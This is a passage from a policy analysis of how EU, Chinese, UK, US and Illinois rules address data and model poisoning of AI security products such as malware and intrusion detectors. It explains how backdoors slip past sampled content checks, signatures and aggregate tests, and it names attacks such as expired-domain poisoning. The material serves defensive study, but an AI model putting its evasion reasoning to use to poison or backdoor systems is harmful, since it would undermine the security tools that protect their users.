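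The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting rules cover poisoning much better than the AI Act's rule on reporting serious incidents, but like other reporting laws, they apply only once the company knows about the attack. Regular testing could reveal an attack, but the Cyber Resilience Act does not require it until December 2027.

A researcher's demonstration triggers the duty to repair, once that duty applies, but not the reporting duty, because the researcher is not a malicious actor. A company in Proofpoint's position could then no longer offer every change to customers as an optional best practice. It would have to decide whether the weakness was a vulnerability under the Act and, if so, deal with it.

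### Compensation from December 2026

The revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for harm caused by a defect, even if the victim cannot prove negligence. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act does not make manufacturers liable in this way.

In deciding whether a product is defective, courts must consider its ability to keep learning after sale and the cybersecurity requirements that bear on its safety. The manufacturer remains responsible for faulty updates and missing security updates, as long as these are within its control. It cannot reduce its liability to the victim because a third party contributed to the harm, so an antivirus company whose retrained model destroyed customers' files could not answer their claims simply by blaming whoever poisoned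 the model.

But the directive protects only individuals, and only against certain kinds of harm, including injury, damage to property and the loss of data that they do not use professionally. A family could claim for the cost of restoring photographs that a poisoned antivirus product had deleted. The power company would have to rely on its contract to recover losses from a lost day of business. A patient hurt when ransomware shut down a hospital might have a claim, but would have to connect the injury to a defect in the detector.

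Proof would be difficult, so the directive gives claimants some help. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and they presume a defect if it does not comply. They also presume one if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the type of harm the claimant suffered. A manufacturer may have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This might protect the maker of a detector with a very well-hidden backdoor, but it is unlikely to protect a maker that never checked where its samples came from, because such attacks have long been known.

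Liability applies after harm, so it is not strictly anticipatory governance. It still gives manufacturers a reason to act earlier, because companies with better records will be better able to defend themselves.

### Application dates and the missing standard

Article 15 was due to apply to systems on the Annex III list from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed that date.

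| Rule | Applies from | Effect on AI security systems |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | 2 August 2025 | Covers only the provider of a very powerful underlying model |
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting duties | 11 September 2026 | Cover most installed products |
| Revised Product Liability Directive | 9 December 2026 | Covers new products, for harm to individuals |
| AI Act, Article 15, for uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 | Covers few systems |
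| Cyber Resilience Act, remaining duties | 11 December 2027 | Cover most installed products |
| AI Act, Article 15, for regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Covers few systems |

One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that companies were meant to have standards and guidelines before the high-risk rules came into force. The relevant cybersecurity standard, iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, is a draft. Its stated scope repeats the list in Article 15 almost word for word. Once the standard is finished and the EU has formally recognised it, companies that follow it will be presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

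The high-risk rules will apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The amendments do not settle whether retraining on new data counts as a change of design. If it does not, a company could keep retraining an old high-risk system for years with no duty under Article 15 to check the data, even though each retraining gives an attacker a new opportunity.

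### Vagueness and overlap

Article 15 does not specify how much resistance is enough, so a provider that measures how much a little poisoned data degrades its detector cannot tell from the text whether the result is acceptable. Words such as "appropriate" leave the first judgement to the provider, and for most uses in Annex III no outsider checks that judgement before the system goes on sale.

The distinction between accidents and attacks adds to the uncertainty. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) points out that a model's outputs can change unintentionally for adversarial or non-adversarial reasons, and that the cause may lie in the model, its inputs or its training data. Article 15(4) requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, which sounds stricter than the "appropriate" measures Article 15(5) requires against attacks.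 A provider whose detector is getting worse may not know whether the cause is an error or an attack, but it has a duty in both cases.

Defenders of flexible wording can reply that a fixed threshold would quickly become obsolete. Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* explains the Act's controls by the principles of precaution and proportionality, and proposes criteria for adjusting them to different risks. The European Commission's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act*, a study of the original proposal, adds that the requirement applies to the AI system as a whole. A provider could therefore comply by surrounding a fallible model with other protections, as CERT/CC advised in 2020. These are good reasons to avoid a single number in the statute, but they do not explain how a small company should choose its measures before the standard is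 ready.

Other critics object to the number of laws that apply at once. The AI Act's cybersecurity and reporting duties apply alongside the GDPR and sector-specific rules, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act, US NIST Target Cyberattacks on AI Systems* (2024). The Digital Omnibus reduces some of this duplication. A high-risk system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements now counts under both laws as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15, provided that its declaration of conformity covers that part. The Commission must also specify by August 2027 where existing product-safety laws protect people as well as the AI Act does, so that providers need not do the same work twice.

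Makers of AI security systems may have to report the same incident under both NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act, but the larger problem is that no binding text requires them to defend their training data against poisoning. European standards bodies are writing separate standards for antivirus and intrusion-detection products under the Cyber Resilience Act, and these standards could cover the attacks listed in Article 15 of the AI Act without any change to either law.

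## China's checks on training data

China expects companies that offer generative AI to the public to check their training data before they use it. The checks mainly look for content that Chinese law forbids, so they would probably miss a backdoor hidden in ordinary text. China also expects companies to record where their data came from, and these records are more useful against poisoning.

### What the standards require

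TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, set out checks on training data in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard numbered GB/T 45654-2025, built on that document and took effect on 1 November 2025. Both documents have the same numerical limits on harmful content in training data.

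A company starts by checking each source, which can be a web domain, a data supplier or an open dataset. It examines a random sample and must not collect from the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". After collecting the data, it samples again and applies the same limit before training. It then filters all the data using methods such as keywords, classification models and human spot checks. Two further samples test whether the filtering worked:

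- People examine at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% must pass.
- Software examines at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% must pass.

The 2024 document applied these tests to the training data as a whole. The 2025 standard applies them separately to text, images, audio and video.

Under the 2024 definition, an item fails if it contains any of 31 listed risks. Eight concern "socialist core values" and include inciting subversion, promoting violence and spreading false and harmful information. Nine are forms of discrimination, and most of the rest concern business violations and other people's rights. The list does not include tampering with a model.

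The 2025 standard has a clause on backdoors, which the earlier version lacked. Providers must regularly inspect their models for backdoors and deal with any they find, for example by further training. Assessors judge this from paperwork, looking for a technical plan and records that the provider carried it out. The standard specifies no method or detection rate, so a provider could comply using a scanner that misses most backdoors. Another clause covers algorithmic manipulation by requiring providers to monitor inputs for injection and adversarial attacks. Assessors again rely on documents and logs.

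### Legal force and scope

The State Administration for Market Regulation classes GB/T 45654-2025 as a "recommended" standard, so it is not binding on its own. Its practical force comes from China's Interim Measures on generative AI, in effect since August 2023. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, describes the 2024 document as the benchmark for the security assessment in Article 17 of those measures. Companies submit the assessment report when they file a service with the authorities. The 2025 standard also supports filing and mainly targets services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people.

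Under the 2024 document, a company could assess itself or hire an outside assessor. The people responsible for the company, its safety assessment and its legal compliance had to sign any self-assessment. The company could depart from a requirement if it proved that another measure was equally effective. The filing system still requires companies to act before any attack occurs, as Article 15 of the EU's AI Act does for providers of high-risk systems.

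However, the standard covers only services that generate text, images, audio, video or similar content for the public. Cylance's antivirus engine and the intrusion detector in the earlier hypothetical don't generate such content. A malware scanner that uses a language model would also fall outside the standard if only a company's own analysts used it. The standard would cover a security chatbot open to the public.

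The checks may still partly protect products outside the standard. If a security company builds its scanner on a model that someone else has filed for a public service, that model's training data should already have gone through the checks. But the security company could then train the model further on its own malware samples without having to repeat the checks.

### The chance of finding a backdoor

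Suppose an attacker wrote a share p of the documents in a training set. A randomly chosen document is clean with probability 1 − p, and n of them are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that a sample contains at least one poisoned document is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

For 250 poisoned documents in a set of 10 million, p is 0.000025. With a sample of 4,000, the formula gives:

1 − (0.999975)^4000 ≈ 0.095, or about 10%

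Reviewers would have to read about 120,000 documents to have a 95% chance of including a poisoned one. With a larger training set, the required sample of 4,000 would be even less likely to include one. The largest model that Souly and colleagues poisoned was trained on the equivalent of about 155 million documents. A sample of 4,000 from that set would have a 0.6% chance of including any of the 250 poisoned documents.

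These figures also hold only if the reviewer recognises the poison. Someone checking for subversion and discrimination has no reason to reject a harmless-looking technical document, and documents of that kind produced the most effective backdoor in Hu and colleagues' experiments. Even if the reviewer rejected it, the training set would still pass, because the 96% threshold allows 160 failures in 4,000.

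The software check covers many more documents. A 10% sample of the same set would contain 25 of the 250 poisoned documents on average, and almost certainly at least one. But the software checks for the same listed risks, and the threshold allows 20,000 failures in a million documents.

The sample size is reasonable for the standard's main purpose. If 4% of a training set is forbidden content, a random sample of 4,000 will usually estimate that share to within about 0.6 percentage points. This is precise enough to tell whether a filter is working, but a backdoor can depend on a few hundred documents, too few to noticeably change the estimate.

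### Poison that the checks could catch

Content checks are more likely to catch poisoned data when it contains forbidden content. A reviewer who saw one of Souly and colleagues' examples of a model obeying a harmful request could recognise the answer as harmful without knowing about the trigger. The 2025 standard requires a second person to approve every item of safety training data that human or automatic labellers prepare. For other labelled data, the company must spot-check each batch and discard the whole batch if it finds forbidden content. An attacker working for a data contractor would therefore do better to hide the examples in ordinary training tasks, where a spot check might miss them.

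False medical articles could also fail as "false and harmful information", but the reviewer would need to know enough medicine to recognise the errors.

Checking each source separately makes a concentrated attack easier to find. If an attacker buys a website with 1,000 pages and poisons 250 of them, a random sample of 20 pages has a 99.7% chance (1 − 0.75^20) of including at least one poisoned page. A reviewer looking for tampering might notice something odd, but the standard does not require reviewers to look for tampering and sets no minimum sample for each source. If the attacker instead left one comment on each of 250 websites, no source would stand out.

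The standard is also relevant to the expired-domain attack on datasets that consist of web addresses. A company must treat whatever it downloads from those addresses as data it collected itself, so it has to check the content as collected rather than rely on the dataset's publisher. But the check would reject the attacker's replacement pages only if they contained forbidden material. Comparing hashes, which Carlini and colleagues recommended, would reveal any change to the content.

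Companies must record details such as the time and source of collection for data they gather themselves, and must obtain assurances about the source, quality and safety of data they buy. Assessors check at least 1,000 self-collected items for collection records. Records of origin could help most after someone discovers an attack. A developer that found one poisoned document could use them to look for others from the same website or supplier, remove those documents and retrain the model, but the records would not prove that the remaining data was clean.

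The standard also requires several sources for each language and type of data. This limits the damage a single bad supplier can do, but it gives an attacker more places to publish poisoned data.

### The Ministry of State Security's warning

On 5 August 2025, the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, warned that polluted training data threatened national security. Citing unnamed research, the ministry said that a training set with 0.01% false text can increase harmful output by 11.2% (Zou, 2025, *Polluted data poses risk to AI safety, ministry says*). It called for stricter supervision of data sources, risk assessments and systematic data cleaning.

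The figure probably comes from Alber and colleagues' study of medical misinformation, because the poisoned share is the same and the results are close. Kowatek's *It's remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, a repost of a news article about that study, reports that over 10% of a model's answers contained wrong information when 0.01% of its training data was misinformation about vaccines. At 0.001%, over 7% of answers still contained wrong information.

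If that is the source, the warning presents a medical result as a general claim about AI. TechSpot reports that the poisoned models also became more harmful on medical topics the researchers had not targeted. The effect can therefore spread beyond the targeted topics, but this does not show how poisoning would affect a malware detector. An 11.2% increase in harmful output also does not mean that 11.2% of answers were wrong, since clean models make mistakes too.

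The training-data standard lets 4% of the manual sample fail, which is 400 times the share of bad text that the ministry called dangerous. The two percentages do not measure exactly the same thing, but if the ministry's figure is right, passing the sample test may not make a training set safe.

### Enforcement in 2026

The ministry issued another warning about data poisoning on 21 April 2026, according to Trivium China, a research firm. In the same week, the OECD's *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, described a covert industry that inserted false data and backdoors into large models.

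Chinese discussions of "poisoning" often include a form of marketing. *解决AI数据“投毒”问题,刻不容缓*, from the newsletter datayuan, describes brands that pay companies to flood the web with promotional text so that chatbots will repeat it. Like the Pravda network's pages, this text counts as data poisoning only if a developer trains on it.

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, included data poisoning in an enforcement campaign that began in April. Its July statement, republished as 凤凰网's *中央网信办专项行动* (2026), reported action against more than 14,000 AI products and the removal of nine open-source datasets. The regulator did not say what was wrong with the datasets or how many cases involved poisoning. Officials in Zhejiang province ordered improvements covering training data safety and poisoning, while Jiangsu invited the public to report cases. The AI company DeepSeek added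 anomaly-detection software to its data collection and preparation to stop malicious samples from covertly manipulating its models, which is closer to a defence against backdoors than a keyword filter is.

The campaign's second phase turned to what AI systems produce. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) lists the phase's targets as false information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation and harm to minors. Chatbot companies also tightened their review of training content during this phase.

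On 6 December 2026, the cybersecurity bureau of China's Ministry of Public Security published the results of inspections of AI models and services that companies had already filed or registered. *China's Police Found Training-Data Problems at Over 60% of the AI Firms* (Faisal, 2026) reports that more than 60% of the companies had problems with how they sourced, labelled or used their data. The police did not say how many companies they had inspected, and these problems could include faults unrelated to poisoning.

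In *公安部网安局：生成式人工智能安全，需要我们共同维护* (每日经济新闻, 2026), the cybersecurity bureau of China's Ministry of Public Security criticises companies for focusing on making models "say fewer wrong things" while lacking verifiable control over how data moves and is used. It says filing is an entry procedure, not proof of security, and tells companies that build on a filed model to assess their own services. It also warns that written rules may count against a company that cannot show it followed them. If inspectors apply that to backdoor checks, a technical plan will no longer be enough without convincing records.

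CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the State Administration for Market Regulation's standard, doubts that China can enforce its stricter requirements while AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly. The police results give some support to that doubt, though they also show that checks are taking place.

Security products outside the generative AI standard are still subject to China's general cybersecurity duties. 新华网's *公安机关深入开展“护网—2026”专项工作 全力强化网络空间安全保护和综合治理* (2026) describes new rules on police inspections and data-security risk assessments. In one case, police in Wuhu ordered an organisation to correct its security after malware took over a router, although a quick response had prevented serious consequences. Police could therefore intervene before an insecure detector caused serious harm, but they would need to recognise poisoned data as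 a security failure.

### Data checks and censorship

The content rules also serve censorship. TC260's 2024 document barred companies from training on any information that China blocks under its cybersecurity laws and policies. Both documents require a library of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords, with at least 200 for each of the eight risks to "socialist core values". A company could use the same filter to remove both criticism of the government and calls for violence.

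Some experts extend the idea of poisoning to political content. Zhang Xi, a professor of cybersecurity in Beijing quoted by Zou, counted as poisoners any adversaries who plant content contrary to socialist values, and gave separatist output about Tibet from foreign models as an example. Under that definition, an accurate news report could count as poison. Zhang also wanted to make malicious poisoning a crime, which would endanger journalists and critics if the law adopted the same definition.

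Later rules continue to combine content control with data security. According to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, a December 2025 draft on human-like AI services required training data to be traceable, "value-aligned" and protected against poisoning or tampering. Traceability and protection against tampering do not depend on which values a government accepts, so another country could require source records, a second reviewer for sensitive training examples and regular backdoor inspections without adopting China's list of forbidden content.

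## British and American security codes for data and models

Under a voluntary UK code of practice from January 2025, developers should protect AI systems against poisoning by recording where training data came from, checking it, controlling who can change it, and testing each model before release. The code covers ordinary spam filters and malware detectors, which the EU's AI Act mostly leaves out. American agencies recommend similar measures in more technical detail. These controls work better against someone who tampers with clean data or a clean model than against poisoned data that arrives through a channel the developer opened on purpose, as in the attacks on Gmail and Microsoft.

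### The UK code and the ETSI standard

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) has thirteen principles, which cover an AI system from design to disposal. It lists data poisoning and indirect prompt injection among the reasons AI needs a code separate from the one for other software. It applies to any AI system that somebody intends to deploy, whatever its size or risk, but excludes academics' research systems and, in most cases, companies that only resell other people's models.

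The code divides responsibility among developers (who create or adapt a model), system operators (who put it to use) and data custodians (who control the data it needs). In the earlier hypothetical of the poisoned intrusion detector, the company is both developer and operator, and each customer that sends it traffic records is arguably a custodian of those records. The attacker, who held an ordinary paid account, was formally a custodian too. The company therefore cannot leave checking the data to whoever supplies it.

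In the code, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, but no law obliges anyone to follow either. The code recommends that companies make sure their outside providers follow it, and a hospital could make this binding by writing it into its contract with the detection company. A court might also consult the code when deciding what a careful developer would have done, though the code doesn't provide for this.

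The British government intended the code to become an international standard. ETSI, a European telecommunications standards body, published a first version in April 2025, with 13 principles and 72 trackable parts (ETSI, 2025). In December it adopted a full European standard, EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (ETSI, 2025), whose provisions are almost identical to those of the British code. In *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the British technology trade association techUK also traces the standard to earlier British and American guidelines.

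National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt EN 304 223 and withdraw any conflicting standards. Adoption does not turn a standard into law. The Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no related EU directive or regulation, which suggests that a company cannot use the standard to claim a presumption of compliance with the AI Act. The standard refers to a companion document on assessing conformance, so a customer could ask a supplier for an assessment instead of relying on the supplier's assurances.

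| Control | Status in the UK code | What it can stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes for shared model components | Required | Tampering with a model on its way to the user | A backdoor already in the model |
| Records of where data came from | Required for public data, otherwise mostly recommended | Nothing directly, but they help a developer remove known poison | Poison that nobody discovers |
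| Access controls | Required | Changes to data or parameters by intruders and some insiders | Data sent through an open channel |
| Checking and cleaning data | Required | Crude poison, such as emails stuffed with dictionary words | Samples that look normal |
| Security testing before release | Required | Most availability poisoning | Backdoors with an unknown trigger |
| Monitoring for changed behaviour | Recommended | Prolonged use of a model that has visibly got worse | Dormant backdoors and most targeted poisoning |
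| Restoring a known good version | Recommended | Further damage after discovery | Poison present in every saved version |

### What a hash and a signature prove

A cryptographic hash, the short fingerprint of a file mentioned earlier, is a number that is often 256 bits long. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. Developers use this to detect tampering:

1. The publisher computes the hash of a file F, written H(F), and publishes it.
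2. The user downloads a file F′ and computes H(F′).
3. If the two numbers match, F′ is the file that the publisher hashed. If they differ, the user discards it.

An attacker who takes over the publisher's website can replace both the file and the hash. A digital signature prevents this. The publisher combines the hash with a secret key to produce the signature, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Without the secret key, the attacker cannot sign the altered file. The UK code requires developers to release hashes for the model components they share, but does not mention signatures.

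The American guidance is stricter. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with CISA, the FBI and the cyber agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the UK, recommends signing the original data and having each person who later changes it sign the revision. The developer records these changes in a ledger that allows additions but not deletions. Before each training run, the developer checks the database's certificate and abandons the run if the check fails. An employee who secretly relabelled stored malware samples would then either leave a signature or cause the check to fail.

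However, a valid signature does not show that the data was clean when somebody signed it. In the notation used earlier, if the attacker's examples P arrive before the signing, the developer signs D ∪ P, and the signature stays valid until somebody removes the poison. Hashes would not have helped Microsoft in 2013, because the crafted files arrived exactly as the attacker had sent them. Hashes also do not help if an attacker edits a Wikipedia article just before the site takes a snapshot. The NSA guidance cites an estimate that an attacker could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia in this way.

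Text crawled from the open web has no approved original to compare it with. The guidance suggests looking for consensus instead, for example by trusting an image's caption only if the two appear together on many websites. But agreement is good evidence only when the sources are independent. An automated spammer can post the same comment on thousands of pages, and antivirus companies copied one another's mistakes after Kaspersky Lab's experiment with VirusTotal. The agencies advise organisations that lack the resources to vet web-crawled data not to use it for now. This advice is sensible for a company with a small classifier, but hard to follow for one that builds on a large language model.

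### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a product, with their versions and suppliers. When somebody finds a flaw in a component, companies can search their lists for the products that contain it. The UK code cites this practice in its principle on supply chains.

A bill of materials for a model would add the base model it was built on, the hash of its parameters, the training software and the tests it had passed. One for data would list each source, its supplier, the date of collection and a hash of the content. If a researcher reported that a website had hosted poisoned documents in March, the developer could search the data list for that address and month, find the training runs that used those pages, and use the model lists to find every product derived from those runs. It could then remove the pages, retrain the models and warn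 the customers. Without the lists, it would have to search all its stored text, which it might not have kept.

The code's requirements come close to this for public data. It acknowledges that developers will probably discover poisoning only after training, "if at all", and therefore requires them to document where they obtained public training data and how they used it. It recommends recording at least the source, such as a URL, and the date and time.

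Security companies get much of their data from customers and malware-sample exchanges, which these provisions may not cover. For such data, the code has a general requirement to keep an audit trail for datasets and recommends recording sources, including feedback from use. Listing a source only as "customer traffic, January 2026" would be accurate, but the auditor in the hypothetical could not use that entry to separate the attacker's records from the hospital's. The company would need to know which account sent each record.

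The code also requires developers to delete the relevant data securely when they retire a model, which may undermine these records. Deletion protects confidential information, but it could also destroy evidence needed if somebody later found a backdoor in a newer model trained on the same data.

A bill of materials also depends on what suppliers know. The NSA guidance recommends obtaining formal certification that a dataset or model is free from known compromised data. A supplier could honestly certify a model that contains a backdoor nobody had found.

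### Access, cleaning and dilution

The UK code requires developers to train models in a separate environment, where people and programs have only the permissions they need. This protects against model poisoning by an intruder, and by an employee whose job does not involve changing the model. Developers who offer an interface to outsiders must also limit attacks through it. The code suggests capping the number of requests so that an attacker cannot "rapidly poison a model". A cap might have hindered the spammers who flagged huge quantities of their own mail as "not spam", and it slows evasion by someone who needs hundreds of attempts. It would not have stopped the attacker in the hypothetical, who used one account to imitate a small business.

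The code also recommends checking that a model's outputs do not let users reverse-engineer its private workings. Proofpoint's email headers would have failed such a check, because researchers used the scores in them to copy its spam filter.

Developers must check and clean their data before training and again whenever they revise a model in response to feedback or continuous learning. The NSA guidance suggests using anomaly detection to remove statistically unusual examples. Such a filter would easily find the dictionary-attack emails, which contained far more words than normal mail. It is less likely to find harmless programs containing a pattern chosen to resemble ordinary software, like those used in the experiments on malware classifiers.

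The agencies also recommend adding clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned samples if there are only a few. This works for a simple spam filter, but five months after the advice appeared, Souly and colleagues reported that extra clean text made little difference to backdoors in language models.

### Hold-out tests before retraining

A hold-out test uses examples that the developer keeps out of training. For a product that retrains regularly, the procedure would be as follows:

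1. The developer builds a test set from sources that outsiders cannot influence, and locks it.
2. It trains a candidate model on the old data and the new batch.
3. It runs the current model and the candidate on the test set and compares their verdicts.
4. It releases the candidate only if no important category has got worse by more than a fixed margin.

Suppose the test set for the earlier spam filter includes 50 old emails with fraudulent invoices. If the attacker's harmless messages had lowered the score for "invoice", many of the 50 would get through, and the developer would hold back the release.

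It could then look for the cause by retraining with half of the new data at a time. If the data came from 1,000 accounts and a single account had caused the fault, about ten rounds would identify it, because each round halves the number of possible accounts. This works only if the developer recorded which account supplied which data.

A total score can hide a targeted attack. If a detector catches 9,800 of 10,000 malicious test files and poisoning makes it miss a family with two files in the set, its detection rate falls from 98% to 97.98%. Ordinary retraining could easily change more verdicts than that. Separate results for each family would show the problem more clearly, but the developer would need to know about every family and have enough files from each. In the hypothetical, the attacker taught the detector to ignore the attacker's own tools, which no test set contained.

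The NSA guidance calls for validation each time new data or user feedback enters a model. The UK code is less clear about routine retraining. It requires security testing of every model a developer releases, but only recommends retesting for "major" updates. A company that retrains weekly could argue that no single update is major. Companies that adopt someone else's model must re-run evaluations on it. Those evaluations might show that the model performs badly, but finding a backdoor would take a specialised scanner, with the limits described earlier.

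### Noticing a change and undoing it

The code requires operators to log what their systems and users do but only recommends that they analyse the logs for signs of poisoning, so an operator could meet the requirement without anyone reading the logs.

Reading them would not settle whether a change was an attack. The NSA guidance suggests, as a rule of thumb, that gradual change is more likely to be drift and abrupt change is more likely to be an attack. That rule could miss a patient attacker who adds a little poison at each retraining, and targeted poisoning may leave the overall figures unchanged. The guidance's examples of drift include an antivirus product's model failing to recognise a new type of malware, but a poisoned detector would look the same to its owner. The UK code more cautiously recommends looking for both sudden and gradual changes that could affect security.

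The guidance also suggests combining several models, since poisoning may affect only some of them. This helps if the models learned from different data, but models trained on the same malware samples may all have the same blind spot.

Once the developer confirms an attack, it needs a version of the model from before the poisoning. The code requires a recovery plan but only recommends the ability to restore a "known good state". In the hypothetical, the company could restore the model it used before the March retraining. That model would lack eight months of learning about new attacks, so the company might keep out one group of attackers but let in another. It would do better to use the old model briefly while it retrained on all the data except the attacker's records.

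Identifying a "known good" version also requires knowing when the poisoning happened. If the poison was already in a language model the company bought, none of the company's saved versions would be clean.

### NIST's control overlays

NIST is developing more detailed guidance as overlays. An overlay is a selection of controls from SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security measures, adapted to a particular kind of system. In January 2026, NIST (2026) released a discussion outline for "predictive AI", the category that best fits most security classifiers. The outline's two examples are predicting equipment failures and screening job applicants, so it does not deal with the special problem of a detector that has to accept hostile input.

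The outline links each control to specific attacks in NIST's taxonomy, which the UK code rarely does. It suggests giving training programs and monitoring tools their own identities, with access only to the data they need. It also expects organisations to set quality measures, including resilience against known attacks, and not to deploy a model that fails them. This is stricter than the UK code's testing requirement, though each organisation sets its own passing threshold. The outline also proposes automated monitoring for attempted poisoning and evasion.

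The proposed additions include controls on provenance and the authenticity of components, and a control that restricts inputs to trusted sources. A mail filter cannot apply the last control to incoming messages, but its developer could apply it to the messages used for training.

NIST planned to publish a draft for comment by the third quarter of the 2026 fiscal year (April to June). The project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed only the outline and an earlier concept paper when NIST updated it on 20 October. That update changed the project's name because an executive order required agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". NIST expects to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

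### Requirements for defence contractors

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the annual defence authorisation act, requires the Secretary of Defense to write a security framework that covers data poisoning and tampering with AI systems. The secretary must then make the framework binding on contractors by changing the procurement rules or taking similar action. The section covers any machine-learning system that the department acquires, along with its parameters and training data. It would therefore cover a malware detector that the Pentagon bought, whereas the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems probably would not.

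The requirements must be proportionate to the risk, and the secretary has to weigh their benefits against how much they would slow AI development. Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework, only for a progress report within 180 days. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), which covers the department's own conduct, set firmer deadlines. It required a department-wide policy by mid-June 2026 on threats such as model tampering, prompt injection and supply-chain attacks, followed by a report to Congress by 31 August.

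The framework is meant to become part of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the Pentagon's programme for assessing contractors' security, according to *CMMC for AI?*, an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring. SecurityInfoWatch's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has suspended Phase II, which was due to begin on 10 November. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, expected contractors' comments to influence the changes. The suspension does not repeal Section 1513, and the Pentagon could still put AI requirements directly into contracts, but it has lost, at least for now, the most obvious way to check that contractors comply.

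### Illinois and the protection of model weights

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers the security of the largest models. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026 (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Its main duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10^26 computing operations.

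From January 2027, these developers must file a disclosure statement and pay a fee. From 1 January 2028, they must publish and follow a framework that includes their practices for protecting "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised modification or transfer. "Unreleased" probably includes the weights of a model that customers use over the internet but cannot download, though the Act does not define the word.

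The provision addresses model poisoning by an intruder or a disloyal employee, but a developer could protect its weights very well and still train on 250 poisoned documents. The Act also does not set a level of security for the weights. As in California, tampering with the weights is a reportable incident only if it results in death or injury.

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the Act largely follows the laws of California and New York. Its main innovation is an annual independent third-party audit, also from 2028, which neither of the other states requires. The auditor must have access to unredacted documents, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The audit can lead an outsider to examine a company's controls before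 anything goes wrong, but the auditor checks compliance with the developer's framework and does not have to search the model for backdoors. Although some makers of malware and intrusion detectors earn more than $500 million a year, the Act would not cover an ordinary detector, because training one takes far less computing than training a frontier model.

### Uptake and cost

About 80% of respondents to the British government's 2024 consultation supported the plan for a code and a standard, and between 83% and 90% supported each principle. But supporting a voluntary code in a consultation does not commit a company to following it, and these figures do not show how many companies do. According to the UK government's *Government Response on Cyber Security for AI*, respondents also wanted more detail on implementation and warned that the market might lack the necessary skills.

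The controls probably differ a great deal in the resources they require. An address and a date take about 200 bytes and a hash takes 32, so recording the origins of 155 million documents, the equivalent of the largest training set in Souly and colleagues' experiments, would take only about 36 gigabytes. A person who spent one minute reading each of those documents would need more than 1,400 working years. Testing falls somewhere in between, because the developer has to build a good test set and keep it up to date, but can then run the tests automatically.

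American experience with CMMC suggests that even conventional security rules are a burden. Law360's *DOD's Cybersecurity Program Halt Reveals Compliance Gaps* attributes the Pentagon's pause partly to companies' difficulty in meeting existing standards. This is only indirect evidence about AI, but a contractor that struggles with ordinary access controls is unlikely to keep a signed ledger of its training data. The UK code lets operators consider cost when they choose controls, in line with their own tolerance for risk. An operator may therefore decide that a control is too expensive, even if its customers would bear most of the harm from a poisoned detector.

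## Proposals to regulate before harm, and the objections to them

Several scholars and think tanks want governments to make voluntary controls mandatory, or to create institutions that check AI systems before they fail. None of these proposals would have been certain to stop the attacker in the hypothetical case of the poisoned intrusion detector. But earlier checks on data sources and regular audits might have shortened the eight months in which the detector missed the attacker's traffic.

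Critics answer that lawmakers know too little to write good rules for a changing technology, and that ordinary security practice and liability law already provide much of the needed protection. Poisoning is also difficult to regulate because nobody has a reliable test for a well-hidden backdoor.

### Assessing a use before deployment

Marcus Comiter's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a report for Harvard's Belfer Center, proposed "AI security compliance" programmes modelled on the security rules for payment cards. Before deploying an AI system, the operator would assess how easily someone could attack it, how much damage an attack would do, and whether another method could do the job. It might then keep a person in charge of the decisions, or decide not to use AI at all. Comiter wanted regulators to make these programmes compulsory for high-risk uses and optional for the rest.

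This assigns the assessment to the organization that best understands the consequences, since a hospital knows better than its supplier what would happen if an intruder reached its patient records. But the hospital cannot judge how easy the supplier's model is to poison, because it never sees the training data. It also has few alternatives, since no team of analysts could read all its network traffic. The assessment would therefore rarely persuade a hospital to give up its detector, though it might persuade it to add a second method of detection.

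### Kolt's five principles

Kolt (2024), in *Algorithmic Black Swans*, is concerned with AI failures that are hard to predict and do extreme harm to society. Kolt offers five principles of "algorithmic preparedness" for regulators:

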